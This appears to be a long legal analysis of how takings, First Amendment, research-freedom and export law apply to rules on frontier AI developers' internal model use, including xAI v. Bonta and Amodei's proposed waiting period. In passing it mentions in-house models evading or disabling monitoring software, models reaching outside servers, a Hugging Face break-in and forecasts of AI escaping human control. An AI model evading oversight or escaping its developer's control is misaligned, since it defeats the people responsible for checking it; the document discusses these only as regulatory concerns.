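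Lower courts disagree about whether a state may require companies to disclose trade secrets as a condition of selling ordinary products. In *Philip Morris*, Torruella compared selling a lawful product to building on one's own land. Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies nothing comparable to the temporary exclusive rights over new data that came with Monsanto's registration. Selya agreed that the state could not make the companies choose between keeping their secrets and selling in its market. The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view of drug sales, holding that access to a highly regulated market is a benefit to which a state may attach conditions. It added that in *Horne* the Supreme Court had distinguished surrendering raisins from disclosing the dangers of hazardous substances.

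Musser reports a similar split among scholars. Some believe that a company has no claim if the law never promised secrecy, while others think that a government cannot require a company to give up a trade secret to get a licence.

The bargain argument fits internal use less well than it fits tobacco or drugs. A developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers is not asking to sell it. The developer is more like a landowner who wants to build, and avoiding the disclosure condition might mean moving its research to another state, which is harder than withdrawing a product. The Ninth Circuit also relied on a history of drug regulation going back to 1906, while the first state laws on frontier AI date from 2025.

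A state could reply that an in-house model can endanger the public even if nobody buys it, so safety information about it is more like data on a hazardous chemical than like a crop of raisins. That reply is stronger for test results than for training methods. A state could also offer companies something in return, such as Hattingh's suggestion of a registration or a "safe harbor", meaning protection from some legal liability for companies that comply. New York and Illinois require disclosure statements before development, but they require too little information to test how much a state could demand in exchange for permission to develop.

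### Exemptions, promises and payment

Hattingh warned in September 2025 that existing protections for trade secrets could make future disclosure laws harder to defend. Bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan at the time let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect their secrets, even if the published safety framework became hard to understand. If states always defer to trade secrecy, companies may come to expect it. A court could later treat that expectation as reasonable and require a state to compensate them when it changes course.

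*Philip Morris* supports this concern, because the tobacco companies had no explicit promise and the court inferred their expectation partly from how other laws had treated their ingredients. *Stolfi* shows how an early exception can help a state. Oregon's trade-secret protection had included a public-interest exception since 1987, and the Ninth Circuit counted this against the drug makers.

Hattingh therefore proposes that developers should not be able to redact a trade secret if, without it, the public would not be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages that risk. The state would also need a way to contest redactions. Secrets that mattered less to safety would remain protected, and developers could still withhold information for security reasons.

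If a legislature could remove property protection by announcing that companies should not expect any, the Fifth Amendment would do little to restrain it. The Supreme Court recognised this problem in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), holding that landowners may challenge a restriction that was already in force when they acquired the land. An early public-interest exception would therefore help a state, but would not guarantee that it could publish trade secrets without paying compensation. The exception would help least with secrets that developers already had when the law passed.

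Musser makes four proposals to legislators for reducing the risk of a takings challenge. The first is to stop treating transparency as the default remedy. A state can set a performance standard or rely on existing liability law without requiring a company to publish its methods. For internal use, a state might require human review of certain changes to a training system. Inspectors would still need to check that the reviews took place, but the company would not have to make them public.

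Musser's second proposal is to link disclosure to a benefit such as a licence, avoid promising permanent secrecy, and state clearly when the government may publish. This could conflict with the purpose of a confidential channel. Developers are likely to say more if they trust the agency, and without a promise of secrecy they have a reason to sue before they file anything, as the tobacco companies did. A law could reduce the conflict by promising secrecy in general and listing narrow exceptions in advance. Developers would then know the terms, and the state could use an exception without breaking its promise.

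The third proposal is a procedure for compensation, such as arbitration, which would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law. In the pesticide case, the Supreme Court required Monsanto to try arbitration and left open whether the arbitration rules were constitutional, so Musser slightly overstates the ruling when he says that the Court "blessed" the system. The competitor that used Monsanto's data had to pay for it, but a method posted online could benefit every developer in the world, and the state would probably have to pay. If the method were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, a fair award could make publication unaffordable.

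Musser's last proposal is to prepare for litigation. Governments do not always have to compensate owners for property they take in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom when they regulate to protect public health. Musser thinks these principles might extend to information about safety testing at frontier developers, though no court has decided the point. The Massachusetts law failed despite its public-health purpose because Torruella saw too weak a connection between publishing whole recipes and protecting smokers. A state could more easily justify requiring a developer to disclose that an in-house model had evaded monitoring than requiring it to explain how the model chooses training data.

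## Whether reporting duties compel speech

The First Amendment protects the choice to stay silent, so a company that must write a report for the government can object that the law compels its speech, even if every word of the report is true. In *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, the Ninth Circuit accepted that any law forcing a company to disclose information must satisfy the First Amendment, even if the report goes only to an agency. The level of scrutiny determines how strong a justification the government needs, and the choice of level decides most cases.

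### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone has to say, and few laws survive it. They presume such a law unconstitutional, as Judge Smith (2024) explains in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a Ninth Circuit decision about social media. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The legislature must use a less restrictive measure if one would serve the same purpose.

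Commercial speech gets weaker protection. Its core is speech that does no more than propose a sale, such as an advertisement. In doubtful cases, courts follow *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983) and consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. These factors are guides rather than requirements. The Ninth Circuit also includes some speech that informs people about a possible purchase without proposing one, such as a phone shop's notice about radiation guidelines.

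Two Supreme Court cases supply the tests for commercial speech: *Central Hudson* (1980) and *Zauderer* (1985).

| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* (intermediate) | Commercial speech in general | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
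| *Zauderer* (lenient) | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

Suppose a state makes drinks companies print the sugar content on every can. Under *Zauderer*, a reasonable link between the label and public health would probably be enough. Under *Central Hudson*, the state would have to show that the labels help materially and that it had not demanded more than it needed. Under strict scrutiny, a company could argue that the state should publish the sugar figures itself. The Supreme Court suggested this solution in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), when it struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised reached charity.

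### What California asks about training data

The main test of these rules for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law on training data, AB 2013. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the developer of a generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list of 12 topics from the court's order. Developers must cover:

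- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the data serves the system's purpose, what types of data points there are, and roughly how many
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
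- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that it generated for the purpose

The question about synthetic data comes closest to internal use, since a developer may generate such data with its own models.

The law also covers free services, substantial updates and systems released since the start of 2022, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It has no minimum company size and sets no penalty of its own, although a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI has posted a similar summary while challenging the law.

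### xAI's three claims

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, a company must usually show that it is likely to win.

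On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law. He found the trade-secret claim short on detail, writing that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find a likelihood of success, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer with a stronger record could still bring the same claim.

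Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between xAI's model and competing ones. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI replied that California was trying to influence what xAI's models say, and cited a complaint about biased training data. Bernal pointed out that the complaint came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and found nothing in the law that would regulate or censor models because of their data.

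Bernal then applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the Supreme Court had applied *Zauderer* too rarely outside misleading advertising to rely on it here. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under *Central Hudson*, though not the likelihood it needed. Further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California asked for more than was necessary.

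The vagueness claim failed for similar reasons. "High-level summary" may be unclear on its own, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. Bernal did not decide whether data used in "training" differs from data used in "development", two terms that appear in different parts of the law. The distinction could matter if a developer uses a dataset only for in-house experiments.

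### The appeal

xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit is case No. 26-1591. The company wants strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction, that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, and that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a government rather than statements to the public. Its reply brief adds that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect, as Popular AI reports. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and argues for the lenient test.

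Several groups supported California in amicus briefs, which let outsiders advise a court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient lists on food. It notes that xAI made the same comparison in court when arguing that its data was a trade secret. In response to the point about economic motive, the group argues that tobacco sellers have no commercial reason to mention health risks either, yet courts still treat the warnings as commercial speech.

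Its strongest argument concerns *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit held in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) that governments can rely on the lenient test even if a disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. That precedent undercuts Bernal's main reason for avoiding the test. In its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports relaxed review for accurate information about commercial products.

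These arguments mostly concern customers deciding what to use. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which planned its own brief, gives a reason for disclosure that does not depend on customers. Its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) argues that removing certain training data is probably the best protection against misuse of AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot check whether a developer has removed it unless the developer discloses its data.

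The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is difficult for California because the law says the summary is not limited to the 12 topics. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. If xAI wins, it would get only a temporary injunction, because the trial court has not yet decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

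The court's reasoning could matter much more than the result. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling for xAI based on vagueness or trade secrets would probably have little effect on other AI transparency laws, but a broad First Amendment ruling could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the coalition's brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though judges there could adopt the same reasoning.

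### When transparency becomes opinion

xAI relies heavily on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the owner of the social media platform X challenged another California law, AB 587. Large platforms had to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. They also had to describe their policies on each category and count the posts they had flagged and removed. A company that left out or misstated required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

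The trial court applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that platforms only had to describe their existing policies. The Ninth Circuit reversed in September 2024 and ordered a preliminary injunction against the reports on content categories. Judge Smith held that a platform's terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about what counts as hate speech are not. When California defended the reports as a transparency measure, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a state could not avoid strict scrutiny because a company had already written its opinions down.

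The reporting requirement failed because California had narrower options. For example, it could have required a platform to say whether it moderated a category without defining it, or to provide a sample of removed posts without explaining each removal. Smith did not decide whether those alternatives would be lawful. The state also did not argue that its requirement could survive strict scrutiny, so the case shows little about how a well-defended reporting law would fare.

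AB 2013 is easier to defend. The number of data points a developer used is a fact, and the developer can report it without taking a position on a political dispute. The questions about purpose are less clear-cut, because a developer must explain why it chose or cleaned its data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that nobody seriously disputes why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates, but a company that filters out political material may find its reasons harder to separate from its opinions.

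### Reports that no customer reads

Much of California's defence of AB 2013 would not apply to a report on internal use, because customers cannot buy a model that stays inside the company and a confidential report would not help them choose between products. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit classified Oregon's drug reports as commercial speech partly because they were closely tied to the sale of a product. A developer could argue that a report on an unreleased research model has no such tie, and that strict scrutiny must therefore apply.

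The state could answer that confidential reports are not the kind of compelled speech the First Amendment mainly guards against. A developer that tells an agency how many employees can use a model conveys no message to the public, whereas a driver who has to display a political slogan on a number plate may seem to endorse it.

Several federal appeals courts have given little weight to compelled-speech objections to routine reporting duties. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge to a tax form on which people who received cash payments had to name the payers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit applied a very lenient test when an investment manager objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC. In *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005), First Circuit judges observed that there are thousands of ordinary reporting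 rules, including rules on environmental spills and transport accidents, and saw no need for extensive First Amendment analysis of each one. An AI incident report is more like a spill or accident report than a compelled slogan.

In *Stolfi*, the drug makers argued that strict scrutiny should apply to every mandatory report unless it counts as commercial speech. Oregon argued that strict scrutiny should apply mainly to reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. The majority saw compelling reasons to prefer Oregon's approach. It noted that the drug makers' approwould probably apply strict scrutiny even to the annual tax return in which charities describe their finances and activities. But the court did not choose between the approaches because Oregon's law survived under both.

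The choice of standard could decide a challenge to reporting rules for internal AI use, because a factual report about an unreleased model might face strict scrutiny under the drug makers' approach and very little under Oregon's. No court has decided which applies to such a report. The drug makers' Supreme Court petition also challenges the First Amendment ruling in *Stolfi*, so the approach the majority preferred may not last.

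xAI's own argument could help a state here. If the Ninth Circuit agrees that *Stolfi* concerned reports to government and should not govern public statements, AB 2013 might lose some support while confidential reports keep theirs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology considers the distinction irrelevant to AB 2013, partly because Oregon generally publishes the information it receives.

### Facts and forecasts about risk

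A reporting duty can compel speech even if the state keeps the reports confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online businesses to report the risks their data practices posed to children, although the state had promised to keep the reports confidential. The court held that the requirement forced businesses to give opinions on a controversial subject and effectively made them censors for the state.

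A developer could make a similar complaint about SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries include judgements about what a model might do, and they use the legislature's definition of catastrophe. People also disagree publicly about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology supports disclosure laws but acknowledges Ninth Circuit precedent that treats a "robust disagreement by reputable scientific sources" as a reason not to apply *Zauderer*.

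The state has a good argument that SB 53's risk summaries are more like engineering assessments than the report in *NetChoice* was. That report required businesses to judge how online content might harm children, which could push them to suppress lawful speech. A developer that estimates the chance of an in-house model disabling its monitoring software is assessing the behaviour of a machine. The deaths, injuries and financial damage in SB 53's definition are also easier to define neutrally than hate speech or harm to children. No court has decided whether these differences are enough to avoid strict scrutiny.

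Both sides can cite a recent climate case. Business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws under the First Amendment. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit allowed the state to require reports on greenhouse gases from companies' own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A developer could compare its forecasts of AI risk with the blocked reports on financial risk. The comparison is imperfect because climate-related financial risk concerns a company's business prospects, while SB 53 concerns physical danger and damage. The ruling also doesn't neatly separate facts from opinions, since the indirect emissions in the blocked reports are quantities too.

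The wording of a question may therefore matter as much as its subject. These examples ask about the same in-house model:

| Question to the developer | Type of answer | Compelled-speech risk |
|---|---|---|
| How many employees can use the model? | A count | Low |
| Did the model disable any monitoring software last quarter? | A record of events | Low, if the state defines "disable" |
| How likely is the model to escape your control within a year? | A technical forecast | Uncertain |
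| Is your use of the model socially responsible? | A value judgement | High |

Judge Bea, who dissented in part in *Stolfi*, made a similar distinction. He would have struck down the duty to give reasons for price increases, but accepted that Oregon could require companies to report list prices and sales revenue. The majority allowed both, partly because a company could comply by briefly listing factors such as supply and research costs. A regulator that wanted to avoid the dispute could likewise accept a brief list of the tests a developer had run, without asking the developer to defend its attitude to risk.

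### If a stricter test applies

A requirement to report on internal use could still survive intermediate scrutiny. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit did not require Oregon to prove that reports would lower drug prices, because the state's aim was to correct an imbalance of information between drug makers and buyers. By the same reasoning, a state might not have to prove that reports on internal use prevent disasters, only that officials lack information about serious risks and that the reports supply it. This may be easier to establish than California's claim about consumers, since the state can describe what its own staff do with the reports, though the justification becomes much weaker if nobody reads them.

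Under strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would probably count as a compelling interest. The state would have more difficulty showing that no less restrictive measure would work. Keeping the report confidential would help the state's case, because the developer would not have to address the public. But the developer could propose that officials read its existing test records instead of requiring it to write a new assessment. The state would then have to explain why the raw records are inadequate, perhaps because outsiders could not interpret them without the developer's help.

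The published safety frameworks that the three states require are more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. A court would probably treat them as disclosures to the public, and the Ninth Circuit considers it fairly settled that strict scrutiny applies to such disclosures unless the speech is commercial. Passages about released products have a good claim to be commercial speech, since customers may care how safe those products are. The claim is weaker for passages about models that no customer can use. No court has decided whether different parts of a single framework can receive different levels of scrutiny.

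A reporting law can survive even if a court strikes down part of it. In *X Corp.*, Judge Smith sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without the content categories. California courts normally keep the valid parts of a law if it has a clause saying they should survive. A legislature could therefore put counts and incident records in one section and risk forecasts in another, so that the factual reports would stay in force if a court struck down the forecasts.

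## Limits on the research itself

Some proposals would ban, delay or license AI research instead of requiring reports on it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

Critics of rules on internal AI use appeal to research freedom, a phrase that covers at least three company activities: publishing findings, running experiments, and using a finished model as a tool to develop products. American courts strongly protect publishing, give almost no protection to the use of tools, and have said little about experiments.

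### Publishing, experimenting and using a tool

A law that stops people from publishing is usually a prior restraint, an official ban or licence requirement that applies before something is said or published. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how limits on AI development would fare in court, this protection is strongest for academic work and probably extends to company research, though perhaps more weakly.

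The Supreme Court has never held that the First Amendment protects running an experiment. A developer could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Court said that creating and spreading information both count as speech. But governments have long restricted experiments because of their physical effects. Scientists need approval to test drugs on people or to work with certain dangerous pathogens, even if they only want to learn something. A training run produces knowledge, but it also produces a machine that can act, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

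Using AI to write a product's code is ordinary business activity, and courts usually uphold business regulation that has a rational basis. A developer's best reply draws on Mark and Scher's view that people who use a language model to produce text are speaking through it, much as companies speak by paying for political advertising. On that view, a ban on drafting research papers with a model would burden the speech of the staff who use it. The reply is weaker for more automated research, because an agent that starts 500 training runs overnight is not conveying anyone's message to a reader.

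### The encryption case

The best-known case on software as scientific speech began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. People write and read programs as source code, which a computer must translate into object code before running it.

The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told Bernstein he needed an export licence for all three versions, although it later dropped its claim over the paper. By the time of the appeal, the rules counted posting encryption code online as an export if foreigners could read it, so they covered a normal way of sharing academic work.

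Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the Ninth Circuit in 1999 (*Bernstein v. USDOJ*). Two of the three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion. An agency could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. It had 90 days to decide but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

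The majority called its holding narrow and said much software is not expressive. It distinguished encryption products from scientific ideas, and warned that blocking the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". Snuffle was closer to an idea, since the code lacked a component and could not encrypt anything by itself. Judge Nelson dissented because he saw source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought Bernstein could challenge how officials had treated him, but not the rules as a whole.

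In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the earlier opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999), so no court has to follow it, even in California. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the government withdrew the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the court sent the case back to the trial judge in 2000. The judge ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

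The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and the Second Circuit took a similar view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Both courts also allowed the government to regulate code based on what it does when someone runs it.

### Algorithms, weights and secret research

Mark and Scher apply this reasoning to AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because people do not explain ideas with trillions of numbers, and the weights are instructions for a machine rather than a person.

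Their argument about weights has less legal support than they suggest. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But a footnote in the opinion leaves the question open, because the program at issue, Snuffle, did not involve object code and neither side had offered evidence about object code's expressive uses. Although the comparison is still reasonable, a challenger could try to supply the missing evidence for weights. For example, scientists who study the inner workings of models publish and examine weights.

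Automation creates a problem for the argument about algorithms. Mark and Scher assumed in 2025 that people write and refine the code, but AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Engineers who read and discuss that code still use it to communicate. But if one agent writes a training algorithm, another runs it and no employee looks at it, the code resembles the instructions to a machine that Mark and Scher would leave unprotected.

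Even full protection for an algorithm would not necessarily include a right to run it. Similarly, a city can let an architect publish the plans for a tower but prohibit anyone from building it.

Some proposals would restrict publication directly by classifying AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That standard comes from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified defence study.

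The main precedent for the government is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a trial judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

This part of the analysis is convincing when applied to a scientist who wants to publish a paper. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, while Mark and Scher acknowledged in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of real harm, but on a far smaller scale. The government would also have to connect the expected damage to a particular publication. Frontier developers would have less reason to sue than universities, since they already keep most of their training methods secret.

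### Licences with safeguards

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing, under which a developer would need approval before training a model, releasing its weights or offering access to it. Even if a court treated the model as speech, they expect a licensing scheme to survive if it has these safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
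- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The safeguards come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship. A court might not require all of them for a content-neutral rule, meaning one that does not single out particular topics or opinions.

Safety tests are hard to classify in this way. An examiner who checks whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon is judging what the model writes, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. In response, Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. The precedent fits biological weapons better than loss of control over AI, which Mark and Scher admit some judges may find too abstract.

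They also cite cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software that breaks copy protection, simulates nuclear reactors or helps people make untraceable guns. In each case, someone wanted to distribute software. A company that trains a model in-house distributes nothing, so a requirement to get a licence for training should be easier to defend than those restrictions were.

The *Bernstein* majority's example supports this. A city can require a newspaper to get a building permit for a printing plant, because such permits give officials few chances to censor what the paper prints. A training licence would be similar if officials judged only the model's abilities and the developer's security. It would be much closer to censorship if they could refuse a training run because they disliked the political opinions in the data. An agency might need a new act of Congress to create such a scheme.

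### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI. In *AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) describes what each would involve and reports that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would do | Research activity it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | None directly |
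| Testing and auditing | Require outside tests, with power to block releases and internal training | Experiments |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like that of employees | None directly |
| Speed limit | Impose a wait before a significantly more capable model can improve later ones | Use of a model as a tool |
| Pacing | Block training or deployment if safety and security have not kept up with capabilities | Experiments |

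None of these would stop a company from publishing its findings, although a block on release could prevent it from publishing weights.

Amodei supports the speed limit because he thinks AI could soon build its own successors without human involvement or understanding, which he considers dangerous. He does not want to ban routine uses of AI, such as writing data-filtering code. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which he presents the waiting period as a principled line between the two. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could increase it substantially.

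The delay would give safety work time to catch up, which is also the main argument of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026). Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that monitoring and securing AI systems would matter much more if those systems could build their successors.

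If a developer finished training a much stronger model on 1 March, a 90-day rule would bar it from using that model to improve future frontier models until 30 May. Its researchers could still experiment with the previous model and publish the results, and use the new one for unrelated work. The rule therefore restricts a tool, so the First Amendment objection to it is weak.

The agency's power to extend the wait is easier to attack. The *Bernstein* majority objected to a 90-day limit that officials could extend indefinitely. That opinion is no longer binding and concerned publication, but Congress could easily avoid this objection by setting a maximum period, listing the grounds for an extension and allowing an appeal to a court.

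Deciding which research has to wait would be harder. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and Parekh reports that safety and security work is exempt. But a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capability research. Sorting projects by purpose would require officials to judge the subject of the research, and cautious scientists might drop lawful work. Congress could instead bar the new model from the systems that train its successors, which would be easier to enforce but would also stop some safety work.

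The power to block training restricts research more, because it can prevent an experiment altogether. It would be most likely to survive a court challenge if a refusal required specific evidence, such as a failed containment test, and the developer could try again after fixing the problem.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI developers to stop, thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. He calculates that if AI were six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay the escape by only 84 days, while the proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. This criticism matters legally because a government that has to justify a burden on speech must usually show that the burden achieves something.

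### Who would benefit from the rules

White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) describes the suspicion that large developers want rules to protect their market position and keep new competitors out.

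Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and Sacks argued that it would eventually reach much of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The details of the November plan would determine whether it favours large companies. Audits and embedded evaluators cost money, and the expense would be harder on a small company. The waiting period would mostly burden the company with the strongest model, and it could help that company's competitors catch up. Anthropic's own concessions so far are modest. Besides the 14-day wait, it has postponed its next major training run by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the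 news.

Other companies' reactions do not settle whether AI developers support regulation out of self-interest. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, while *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day. The leading developers might agree because they see the same danger, or because they would all benefit from less competition. A court would rarely strike down an ordinary business regulation because an established company had lobbied for it, so the self-interest objection is mainly one for legislators.

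Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks has said he prefers product liability to government approval. That would avoid prior restraint, since companies would pay for harm afterwards. But product liability mainly covers goods a company supplies to others, so it is poorly suited to a model that stays in-house. A victim such as Hugging Face would probably have to prove negligence instead.

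### Research freedom in Europe

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be free of constraint and academic freedom shall be respected. The guarantee for scientific research is not expressly limited to universities or to publishing, so a company can argue from the text that its in-house experiments are covered.

Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on freedom of research if they are set out in law, necessary and proportionate, and respect its essence. A short delay based on evidence of serious danger would be much easier to justify than a permanent ban on a field of study. A company could also invoke the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16, but that right leaves legislators more room to regulate.

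The AI Act's research exemptions are narrower than the Charter right because they exclude only certain work from the Act. Article 2(6), the exemption for purely scientific work, could cover a model that a company built to study deception and used for nothing else. It would not cover a coding model that customers also use, even when the company was using it on a scientific problem.

Article 2(8), which covers work before a model goes on the market or into service, is more useful to commercial developers because it applies even if the company intends to sell the result. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's isolated July tests would probably have been exempt when they began, but it is less clear whether they would have stayed exempt once the models reached outside servers.

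Automated AI research complicates both exemptions because it involves two models. Suppose a developer uses a finished model, A, to write training code for model B, which it plans to sell. Article 2(8) would cover the work on model B until its release. It probably would not cover model A if the developer had already put that model into service for its own use. Article 2(6) probably would not apply either, since model B is a commercial product.

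The developer could still argue that the Act does not cover purely internal models at all, which is unsettled. Andrš considers that question especially important for AI that builds new versions of itself. Losing the exemptions would not by itself stop the research, because the Act sets no waiting period between models.

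## Export rules on sharing technology with foreign staff

American companies have worked for decades under a security rule that governs what their own researchers may learn. If a company explains certain technology to a foreign employee within the United States, US law treats the conversation as an export to that employee's country, known as a deemed export. Few other rules reach so far into a company's research, so this rule's record is a good place to look for the chilling effects that critics predict from rules on internal AI use.

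Export rules have a chilling effect when they deter people from work the rules would permit. A company might pass over an engineer because the paperwork looks troublesome, or the engineer might avoid a lawful project for fear of prosecution. If an engineer has to stay off a project until a licence arrives, that is the restriction the rule's makers intended, not a chilling effect.

### What counts as a deemed export

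The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), reproduces the definition and a note that the information can take any form, including speech, drawings and formulae.

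Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or learns about it in conversation or in writing. Sharing a password can also require authorisation if the person sharing it knows that this will lead to an unlicensed release. For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, so a foreign employee can run a compiled program without a licence as long as running it reveals no controlled technology.

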